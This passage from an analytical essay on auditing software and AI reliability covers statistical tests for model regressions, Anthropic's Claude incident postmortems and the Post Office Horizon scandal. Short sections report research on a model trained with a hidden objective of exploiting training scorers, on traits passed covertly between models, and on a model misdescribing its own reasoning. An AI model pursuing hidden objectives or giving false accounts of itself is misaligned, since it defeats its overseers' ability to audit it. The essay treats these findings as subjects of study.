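where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the bank accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the real decline. Then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

With only 500 tasks per version, the bank would miss the decline about four times out of five.

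Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because the bank then only has to look at those on which the results differ. If only the new version fails on 6.5 percent of tasks, and only the old one fails on 3.5 percent, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the difference. Rare failures require far more tasks. For example, a rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the number of wrong decisions, but detecting it takes about 23,500 tasks per version when each version is given different tasks.

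### The Verification Tax

Many operators let a model decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to staff. This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. To measure calibration error, statisticians usually group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If 850 of 1,000 answers at 90 percent confidence are right, and 630 of another 1,000 at 60 percent, the gaps are 5 and 3 percentage points and the calibration error is 4 points.

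Jason Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, showed that an estimate of this error from *m* randomly chosen answers, each marked right or wrong, has an uncertainty of roughly

(*L* × ε / *m*)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate and *L* limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. (The exact constant is unknown, and Wang's proof leaves a small logarithmic factor unsettled.) Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many marked answers. For accuracy it takes only four times as many.

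The formula seems to favour better models, since the uncertainty falls when ε does. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, Wang put it at about 2.5 percentage points for a model with a 16 percent error rate, and predicted about 1.7 for one with a 5 percent error rate. But the errors have become rarer faster than the uncertainty has shrunk. The uncertainty is about a sixth of the error rate for the weaker model and a third of it for the better one. In this relative sense, calibration becomes harder to measure as models improve. To keep the uncertainty at a fixed fraction *c* of the error rate, an auditor needs

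*m* = *L* / (*c*³ε²)

so a model that makes half as many errors needs four times as many marked answers. An auditor with far fewer than 1/ε answers will probably not see any errors at all.

Wang also proved that no amount of self-evaluation can replace marking the answers. A model might give the same answers, always with 90 percent confidence, in two possible worlds, one where 90 percent of them are right and one where only 50 percent are. Anything computed from the questions, the answers and the model's confidence will be the same in both worlds, however often the model rereads its work. The calibration error is zero in one world and 40 points in the other, so any estimate of it must be off by at least 20 points in one of them. A second model that judges the answers has the same problem, unless it has an independent way to find out which are right.

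Self-evaluation can still be useful. In Wang's own tests on MMLU, answers given with higher confidence were more often right. Confidence was usually not significantly correlated with the size of the calibration gap, but this is weak evidence because some of the reported correlations appear to be based on only three groups of answers.

Wang extends the cube-root result to similar measures, such as calibration within a minority group. If the group makes up 5 percent of applicants, a random sample has to be 20 times as large. Wang also shows that an auditor who chooses which answers to mark can reduce the uncertainty to roughly √(ε/*m*), which does not depend on *L*. For systems with several steps, the amount of testing needed can multiply at each step. If *L* is 2, it can be 1,024 times as much after ten steps. That is a worst case, and an operator who only wants to know how often the final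 answer is wrong can measure it directly.

Wang sometimes applies the result to accuracy, where it does not hold. On 1,534 law questions, one model got 72 percent right and two others got 68. Wang treats the difference as noise because it is smaller than the 17.5-point uncertainty calculated for calibration. But the difference in accuracy is about 2.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

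Ordinary failure rates become harder to measure as failures become rarer, but the difficulty grows more slowly than it does for calibration. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring any failure rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 failures, so halving the failure rate doubles the number of trials needed.

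## Why a developer may be unable to find faults in its own system

Statistics can show that a system has got worse, but somebody still has to find the cause. The developer is best placed to do this because it has the code, the records and the engineers who made the latest changes. Yet Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, twice took weeks to explain a decline that its customers had already noticed. It published a detailed account each time, but these accounts come from the company at fault and can cover only the faults that somebody eventually found.

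### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company started investigating only in late August. It found three faults, all in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs, of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among the servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of the model's requests.

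Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 25 messages, and 0.8 percent of all messages go to the wrong server. If those messages were spread at random, about 180 people would each see one or two bad answers. If whole conversations were misrouted instead, eight people would get only bad answers and the other 992 would notice nothing. Anthropic received reports that contradicted each other in much this way.

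On 25 August engineers misconfigured some servers that used Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Signs of the compiler fault had appeared in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most likely next token. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random from the most likely. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009, for example, the 16-bit format rounds both to about 0.4004, while the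 32-bit format keeps them apart. Two steps could therefore rank the tokens differently.

In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The rewrite did repair a real fault, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper one and made the system worse. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. This method was supposed to risk mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but with certain settings the compiled version returned completely wrong results.

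Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users' reports pointed to it. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which was no longer much slower than the approximate one.

### Three changes in spring 2026

The second incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes to the product built around the model.

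On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. Internal tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. The code had worked as its developers intended, so any fault was in the specification.

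On 26 March engineers introduced a small change to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of single components and of the whole program, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

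On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to keep the text between its actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers tried removing individual lines of the instructions and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. They withdrew the limits on 20 April.

Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one of these users, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by the agent. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's report does not confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms fit the causes it found. Some users told Fortune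 that they felt "gaslit" by the company's early response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

After the incident, Anthropic gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. This suggests that better models will make better reviewers, but it is only one bug, and the investigators already knew which change contained it. Anthropic also does not report how many sound changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged at the same setting. The engineers had also fixed the bug six days before Opus 4.7 was released.

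### What made the faults hard to find

In both incidents, several causes overlapped. For about a week in 2025, all three faults were active on different models and different hardware, and the result looked like random decline. Overlap can also make a successful repair look like a failure. When Anthropic restored the old reasoning setting on 7 April 2026, the program kept deleting Claude's reasoning for three more days, so anyone who judged the repair by the number of complaints might have concluded that it had failed. In principle, engineers can separate the causes by testing every combination of changes, but the number of combinations doubles with each change, from 8 for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

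Some of the faults also disappeared when engineers looked for them. The compiler fault depended on which calculations came before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same question could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It was an extreme case of what Avižienis and colleagues call an elusive fault. In 2026 an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, and engineers missed the bug even when they tested the version customers had.

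Anthropic's staff were often not testing the version that customers used. Many used a build with new features, and an experiment that ran only on internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A company can therefore use its own product heavily and learn little about the version its customers have. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public build, though someone still has to try new features before customers get them.

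A fault that affects few requests hardly changes average accuracy. Suppose that in 2025 the correct servers completed 80 percent of tasks successfully and the wrong ones 60 percent. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, overall accuracy would fall to 79.84 percent. Detecting that decline reliably would take nearly a million test tasks per version. If 16 percent were misrouted, about 2,600 would be enough. A test that sent its questions directly to the correct servers would never find a routing fault, however many questions it contained. Anthropic therefore decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

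Self-correction makes faults harder to find. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline in 2025 partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Suppose a model makes two mistakes in each task and corrects 95 percent of its mistakes. It will finish 0.95² ≈ 90 percent of tasks correctly. If a fault raises the number of mistakes to three, the model will still finish 0.95³ ≈ 86 percent correctly. Mistakes have increased by half, but an evaluation that marks only the final answer records a drop of four or five points, which might look like noise. Counting the corrections would show the increase at once. Silver offers the Machines' self-correction as proof that nothing is wrong with them, but it would also have made a fault in them harder to see.

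Finally, Anthropic's engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong, because the company's privacy rules limit when they may look at what users write, especially if a user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. An institution that handles medical or financial records would insist on such rules, but they leave the developer dependent on users to notice and report problems. People who use Claude Code interactively can see when its work declines. In an automated process, nobody may notice until several tasks later, as one user pointed out in the discussion InfoQ reports.

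### Code that fewer people read

Silver's mathematicians lost track of the Machines' design because earlier machines had calculated it. Software developers are now partly in that position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that human review had become a bottleneck. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75 percent of new code at Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that people then review it.

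These figures show who wrote the code but not who decided what it should do. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). That help included designing, training and debugging them, but people were still involved at every stage, which Silver could not say of the later steps at U.S. Robots.

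The volume of code is a problem in itself. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes a day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 300 reviewers working eight hours a day. The Claude Code team, which has a separate repository, has moved most of the reading to machines. Claude runs the tests, several agents look for bugs while others vote on the findings, and a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. Anthropic's staff get new features before customers do, and engineers can quickly switch the features off.

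The results are fairly good so far. Between June and September the number of changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent. The total number of reversals may still have grown, since doubling the changes and cutting the share by 40 percent would produce 1.2 times as many. And engineers reverse only the changes they know to be bad, so the figure doesn't measure faults that nobody has found.

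In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software blogger paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude, so they may all miss the same things. In paddo's records, a second model, sometimes from a different company, reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

This is one developer's experience, and people may ask for a second opinion mainly on changes they already doubt. Claude might also have found some of the bugs by looking again. But the result is what one would expect from the research on correlated errors.

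Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had already missed those bugs, so catching a third would be a real gain, but the review would still have missed the other two thirds. When a fault gets through, somebody has to understand the surrounding code to repair it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. That was true of most large programs long before AI, but a person had usually written any given part. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

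### Faults inherited from earlier systems

Even a developer who read every line of source code could miss a fault introduced by the tools. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it adds both tricks to the new version. The programmer can then delete them from the source code, but each new compiler will still contain them because the old one puts them back.

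David Wheeler later developed a check for this. An examiner translates the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it should produce an identical file from that source. The check works only if translation gives the same output every time and the second compiler does not contain the same trick.

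Trained models have no equivalent. If U.S. Robots had repeated its tenth step with an unrelated ninth brain, it would probably have got a different tenth brain, and the difference would not have shown that either was faulty. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a related problem in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They made a language model prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists did not mention them. This happened when both models started from the same base model, but not when their base models were different. So a developer who inspects everything one model passes to its successor may still be unable to tell what the successor will learn from it.

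### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks developers escape too much responsibility when people accept that nobody can understand a system. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people can always understand software in two ways. Intensional understanding comes from asking what its designers wanted it to do and why they built it as they did. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll reasons that somebody decided the system was fit for its purpose and must have had reasons, which others can examine. If outsiders cannot discover those reasons, he attributes this to the power of those who control the system, not the complexity of the technology.

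Suppose the bank's model learns that well-dressed applicants repay their loans more often. Kroll uses an example of this kind to argue that the bank should reject the model, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The bank only has to find out what the model relies on and decide whether that is a sound reason for lending, without tracing the calculation through the network. Kroll is also wary of systems that explain their own outputs, since a wrong answer may come with a plausible explanation.

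He is especially firm about reproducibility. He argues that computers are deterministic, so if a developer cannot repeat what a system did, the cause is poor engineering. He calls this failure "malpractice" where the system ought to be reproducible. He concedes that mathematics limits what anyone can learn by analysing programs, that learned models are hard to understand mechanically, and that a mistake alone does not prove malpractice. He also admits that nobody has worked out in detail what responsible practice would require.

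The Anthropic incidents mostly support him. The company chose to use an approximate method, to let its staff run a different build and to rely on evaluations that were too coarse, and its remedies are changes to those practices. Even the compiler fault followed definite rules. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), and Anthropic eventually wrote a program that reproduced it and shared it with the compiler's engineers.

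The same program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which served as a test oracle. A developer could record the batch size and settings for every request, which would take some storage. But to be able to repeat a request exactly, the developer would also have to keep what the user wrote. Reproducibility therefore conflicts with privacy, and a developer that chooses privacy is not committing malpractice.

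Kroll's argument is weaker for systems without a narrow purpose. A bank can measure how well a loan model does its one job. People use a general language model for thousands of jobs, most of which its developer never considered, so "fit for purpose" is a much less useful standard for it. Knowing the designers' intentions also doesn't show what a trained network has learned, and measuring its outputs can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The argument does work well against Silver, because U.S. Robots chose the design process that left the company unable to examine the Machines.

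### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is calculating, the kind of understanding Kroll thinks people can often do without. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the size of the answer, another determined that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Byerley and Silver asked a Machine to account for its own decision, and this experiment suggests that they could not have relied much on its answer without some way to compare it with the Machine's circuits.

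Using this method, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even a good account covers only one of the answers the model might give. The method also would not have helped in either incident, because the causes all lay outside the model's weights. An engineer who studied Sonnet 4's weights in August 2025 would have found nothing wrong, because they had not changed.

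Interpretability is more promising for finding out whether a model has learned the wrong objective, which is what Calvin suspects of the Machines. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers during training, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the hidden objective. They searched the data as well as using interpretability, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

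## The Post Office Horizon case and the burden of proof

Horizon, the computer system in British post offices, is conventional accounting software, not AI. Most of its calculations are additions and subtractions that a clerk could do by hand. The case is relevant because the Post Office treated the system as sound for most of two decades, while unexplained shortfalls accumulated in branch accounts and courts convicted hundreds of people based on its figures.

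The Post Office was Horizon's operator, while Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, developed the system and ran it from day to day. In 2016 subpostmasters, who run branches under contract to the Post Office, began a group action against it that about 555 people joined. The trial revealed thousands of Fujitsu's internal fault records, and several of its engineers testified. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, used this evidence to decide how reliable Horizon had been.

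### How a fault became a shortfall

Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash at a branch. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, it calculated how much cash the branch should have:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

The subpostmaster then counted the money. Suppose a branch opened with £5,000, received £20,000 and paid out £18,000, leaving £7,000. If Horizon had recorded one £2,000 delivery twice, it would show £9,000, and the branch would appear £2,000 short, just as if somebody had taken the money.

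Double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction goes into two accounts that must balance, does not catch this kind of mistake, because a transaction duplicated in full balances both times. To find the duplicate, somebody has to compare the branch's records with an outside record, such as the cash centre's record of what it sent.

Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) explains a fault of this type, which came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington. It affected subpostmasters who also ran "outreach" branches, such as a van or a village hall that opened for half a day a week. It worked like this:

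1. Horizon logged the subpostmaster out, but the program that did so failed to close another program left over from logging on.
2. The leftover program stayed on Horizon's list of unfinished tasks.
3. The subpostmaster logged back in and recorded a transfer of £8,000 to an outreach branch.
4. Horizon checked the list, found that it was not empty, and treated the transfer as unfinished. It left the delivery screen open with the Enter key working.
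5. Each further press of Enter recorded the £8,000 again and printed another receipt.

The subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, so Horizon recorded £32,000 and the accounts were out by £24,000.

Every pouch of cash was supposed to have its own barcode, so Fujitsu searched for barcodes that appeared more than once. It found 112 possible cases since February 2010, only one of which had led to a call to its support centre. The Post Office or the subpostmasters had corrected 108 of them at the time, and Fraser saw no evidence that anyone had lost money through this fault. But for five years nobody had recognised the fault. A subpostmaster who recorded a delivery twice by mistake would have left the same entries, as the Post Office's own barrister pointed out. Fujitsu exposed the pattern with a simple search across all branches, which no individual subpostmaster could have carried out.

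Other faults altered the accounts in different ways. The years in the table come from the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors and Defects* (2019), and the details come from Fraser's appendix.

| Fault | Years of effect | What went wrong | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000–2010 | Counters failed to copy data to each other, so a transfer within a branch could count twice | Several branches in most weeks |
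| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | Pressing "cancel" while closing the accounts hid a discrepancy from the user | One caller reported £109 |
| Remming in | 2010 | Horizon could record one delivery of cash twice | 14 branches, according to the claimants' expert |
| Suspense account | 2010–2013 | Old entries reappeared in the accounts a year later | 14 branches, with a largest loss of £9,799.88 |
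| Dalmellington | 2010–2015 | Horizon repeated a transfer each time the user pressed Enter | 112 possible cases |

Fujitsu had long known about the Callendar Square fault. *Email from Anne Chambers to Gareth Jenkins re*, a record of messages between two Fujitsu engineers, shows that Chambers told a colleague in February 2006 that the problem had "been around for years". She thought an update in March 2006 had ended it, but Fraser concluded that its effects lasted until 2010. The Post Office told the court that automatic reports had identified cases of the fault without subpostmasters needing to call. However, Fujitsu's *Callendar Square / Falkirk* (2019) records that the subpostmaster at Callendar Square reported it.

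### The prosecutions and the claim of reliability

Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office itself prosecuted people in England and Wales, and public prosecutors brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that in every case the prosecutors asserted or implied that Horizon's data was wholly reliable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. Parliament passed a law quashing convictions in May 2024. Thousands of other people repaid losses that had never happened, and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation by June 2025. The inquiry also heard of bankruptcies, serious illness and suicides.

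By these figures, convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. The rise did not prove that Horizon was faulty, because an accurate new system might have caught thieves whom paper accounts had missed. But the rise was very large, and subpostmasters had been complaining of false figures almost since Horizon was introduced.

The Post Office continued to blame the subpostmasters. After the BBC broadcast a programme about Horizon in 2015, the Post Office said there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches concerned. In July 2016 its solicitors wrote that its investigations had "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct". At the trial, its barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss in the branch accounts because of a Horizon fault.

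Even if that had been true, it would not have shown that a particular shortfall was real. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that one transaction in 10 million produced a false shortfall. That would be 180 false shortfalls over a year of 300 working days. With 12,000 branches, any one branch would have only a 1.5 percent chance of suffering one in a given year. But if thefts caused another 60 unexplained shortfalls, three quarters of all such shortfalls would be false. A system can therefore be right nearly every time while its errors are still the most likely explanation of a particular loss, so a court has to consider the branches that reported shortfalls, not all branches.

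### What the judge and the inquiry found

Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that the robustness of its online replacement was questionable. He found that, with both versions, there was a material risk that Horizon had caused any given unexplained shortfall. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Both experts thought the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust, though the inquiry has since heard evidence that may count against this. Fraser did not decide what had caused any individual claimant's loss.

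He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. An entry they inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu had tried to keep these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have told the Post Office everything about them. Staff used one powerful access role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or roughly once every working day. Nobody can tell how often they altered accounts, because Fujitsu kept no logs of this access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. Since staff could insert entries under a subpostmaster's name, a prosecutor could not properly argue that an entry must have come from the subpostmaster just because it appeared under that name.

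The inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Fujitsu employees had known before Horizon went into use that it could produce false losses and gains. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known. Yet throughout the life of Horizon's first version, the Post Office for all practical purposes "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams has promised to set out the evidence for these findings in a later volume. The Post Office's chair apologised in *We apologise unreservedly*, admitting that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

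The volume's 19 recommendations are mostly about compensation, and none concerns how to check a computer system, so the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) adds little on that question. The rest of the inquiry's report is late. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as unlikely, and there was still no sign of a second volume at the end of November. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend charges. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* lists reports from 30 November 2026 that their investigation focuses on 15 suspects.

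### What the Post Office could not check

The two experts agreed that the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to find out whether a fault had caused a shortfall. Fraser saw no evidence that the Post Office's own IT staff had ever investigated such a question, or could have. Fujitsu kept the fault records, and its employees sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters what they had found. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 further fault records only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

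Fujitsu also held the audit data, a separate record of what had happened at each branch, which nobody was supposed to be able to alter. The Post Office had to request this data, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond a yearly allowance. The Post Office normally relied instead on management data, copies of the transactions in its own systems.

In October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch was paying a £76.09 telephone bill when Horizon reversed the payment. The management data appeared to show that the subpostmaster had reversed it himself. The Post Office sent him a "transaction correction", an instruction to change his accounts. He paid, but denied having reversed anything and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that he was right. The Post Office had called its process of issuing corrections a safeguard against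 faults in Horizon, but in this case the process led a subpostmaster to pay money he did not owe.

Fraser believed that the audit data recorded every key the subpostmaster pressed. Chambers told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that some key presses were missing because Horizon had never captured them. An operator that consulted the audit data would have learned much more than the Post Office did, but it might also have trusted the data too much.

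Subpostmasters could check even less. They could print only the previous 42 days of transactions, later 60, on a till roll that might be as long as a courtroom for a busy branch. Horizon's designers had deliberately left out a button for disputing a shortfall. A subpostmaster could only call a helpline, which meant depending on the organisation demanding the money.

### What it chose not to check

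The Post Office could have bought the audit data in every disputed case. The price was a few hundred pounds, which is little compared with the cost of a prosecution, and Fraser found no sensible reason for its reluctance. It could also have taken its own subpostmasters seriously without Fujitsu's permission. One of them, Mr Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that he had transferred £2,000 between two terminals and that the money had disappeared from the system. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the correct steps. Fraser called this approach "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Silver gave Byerley essentially the same answer as the Post Office when they discussed the Machines.

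When another subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, complained of shortfalls, the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. According to the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier judgment in the same case, the investigation seems to have consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

The clearest example comes from July 2016, when the chief executive, Paula Vennells, read a blog post about the Dalmellington fault and asked for a report that answered its points one by one. A senior colleague called for an urgent review, but later the same day told the staff concerned to "stand down". The Post Office blacked out the reasons in the copy it gave the court, and none of its witnesses explained them. The reason may have been legal advice, since the subpostmasters had begun their action three months earlier. Whatever the reason, neither Fujitsu nor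 the technology prevented the Post Office from starting an investigation. That month its board approved a strategy paper describing its IT as "not fit for purpose".

The Post Office had several motives for not looking for faults in Horizon. It called the litigation "an existential threat" to its business, and Fraser thought its sensitivity about Horizon's reputation sometimes came close to "institutional paranoia". Its managers believed that Fujitsu had the stronger position in their contract and saw it as a "cash cow". And because the Post Office made subpostmasters pay for shortfalls, a false shortfall cost it nothing. If it had had to bear each loss until somebody found the cause, it would have had a financial reason to look.

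Treating every discrepancy as a user's mistake can also hide poor design. Until 2012, branches had to enter their National Lottery sales in Horizon by hand from a separate terminal. The Post Office then introduced an automatic feed, and the value of the corrections it issued for lottery sales fell below £1 million for the year. That value had already dropped from £22.8 million in 2007 to £4.5 million in 2011, so the feed does not explain the whole fall. But Fraser concluded that the feed was meant to remedy a deficiency in Horizon, not to make up for careless subpostmasters.

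The Post Office's inability to investigate Horizon and its unwillingness to do so reinforced each other. It could not diagnose a fault without Fujitsu, which gave it an excuse for accepting Fujitsu's word. Its public confidence in Horizon then made it harder to demand the records that might have proved it wrong. An institution that wants to avoid this has to secure access to logs and fault records when it signs the contract.

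### The presumption that computers work

In England and Wales the law made it easier to convict on Horizon's figures. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had restricted the use of computer records in criminal trials. The solicitor Harris (2025) explains that their admissibility depended on whether anyone had used the computer improperly and whether it had been working properly at the time.

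In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that most errors came from the data people typed in, which the section did little about, and that computers had become too complex to certify easily. A bank's customer, for example, could hardly vouch for the bank's computer. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. The courts then returned to an older rule, developed for machines such as traffic lights. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary".

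There is a good case for some presumption, because almost every trial now involves records from phones, cameras or banks, and most of them are accurate. If prosecutors had to prove that each device worked, trials would take longer and guilty defendants could exploit trivial doubts. The presumption is also rebuttable. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, a defendant who shows that the software may not have been working correctly shifts the burden to whoever relies on it. Section 69 was not a strong protection. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, and a Fujitsu employee could probably have satisfied the same test for Horizon.

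In its response to the ministry, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, objects to the presumption because defendants usually cannot produce evidence to rebut it. Subpostmasters could not do so because Fujitsu held the fault records. The group wants to make prosecutors and software developers responsible for proving reliability.

The presumption also treats "working properly" as a yes-or-no question. Horizon handled nearly all transactions correctly but some wrongly, so it could work at one branch while failing at another. Truthful testimony that the system generally worked would therefore have been weak evidence of whether a particular £2,000 was missing.

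A better rule than either a full return to section 69 or the present one would require prosecutors to disclose known faults, access logs and the results of earlier audits whenever a case depends on software, and to prove that the software was reliable if those records raised a real doubt. Paul Marshall, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed something close to this in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*. Ordinary cases would stay quick, because most records would raise no doubt. The rule would not help if the developer had recorded nothing, and it depends on honest disclosure. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew, even though prosecutors already had a duty to do so.

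The ministry launched its call for evidence in January 2025. Computer Weekly quoted the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, as warning against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Horizon's evidence would be hard to classify this way. A shortfall is a calculated figure, but in the Dalmellington case the software calculated it correctly from false records of transfers.

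The call closed in April 2025. The government appears not to have published a response, and the presumption still applies. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with help from the Post Office, and that campaigners are unhappy with how slowly those cases are being reviewed.

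### A system that made the accusation itself

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Unlike at the Post Office, where people decided whom to accuse, MiDAS could accuse claimants without human involvement. When a claimant and an employer reported different earnings, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many of these went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If no reply arrived within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment, with penalties of up to four times the sum.

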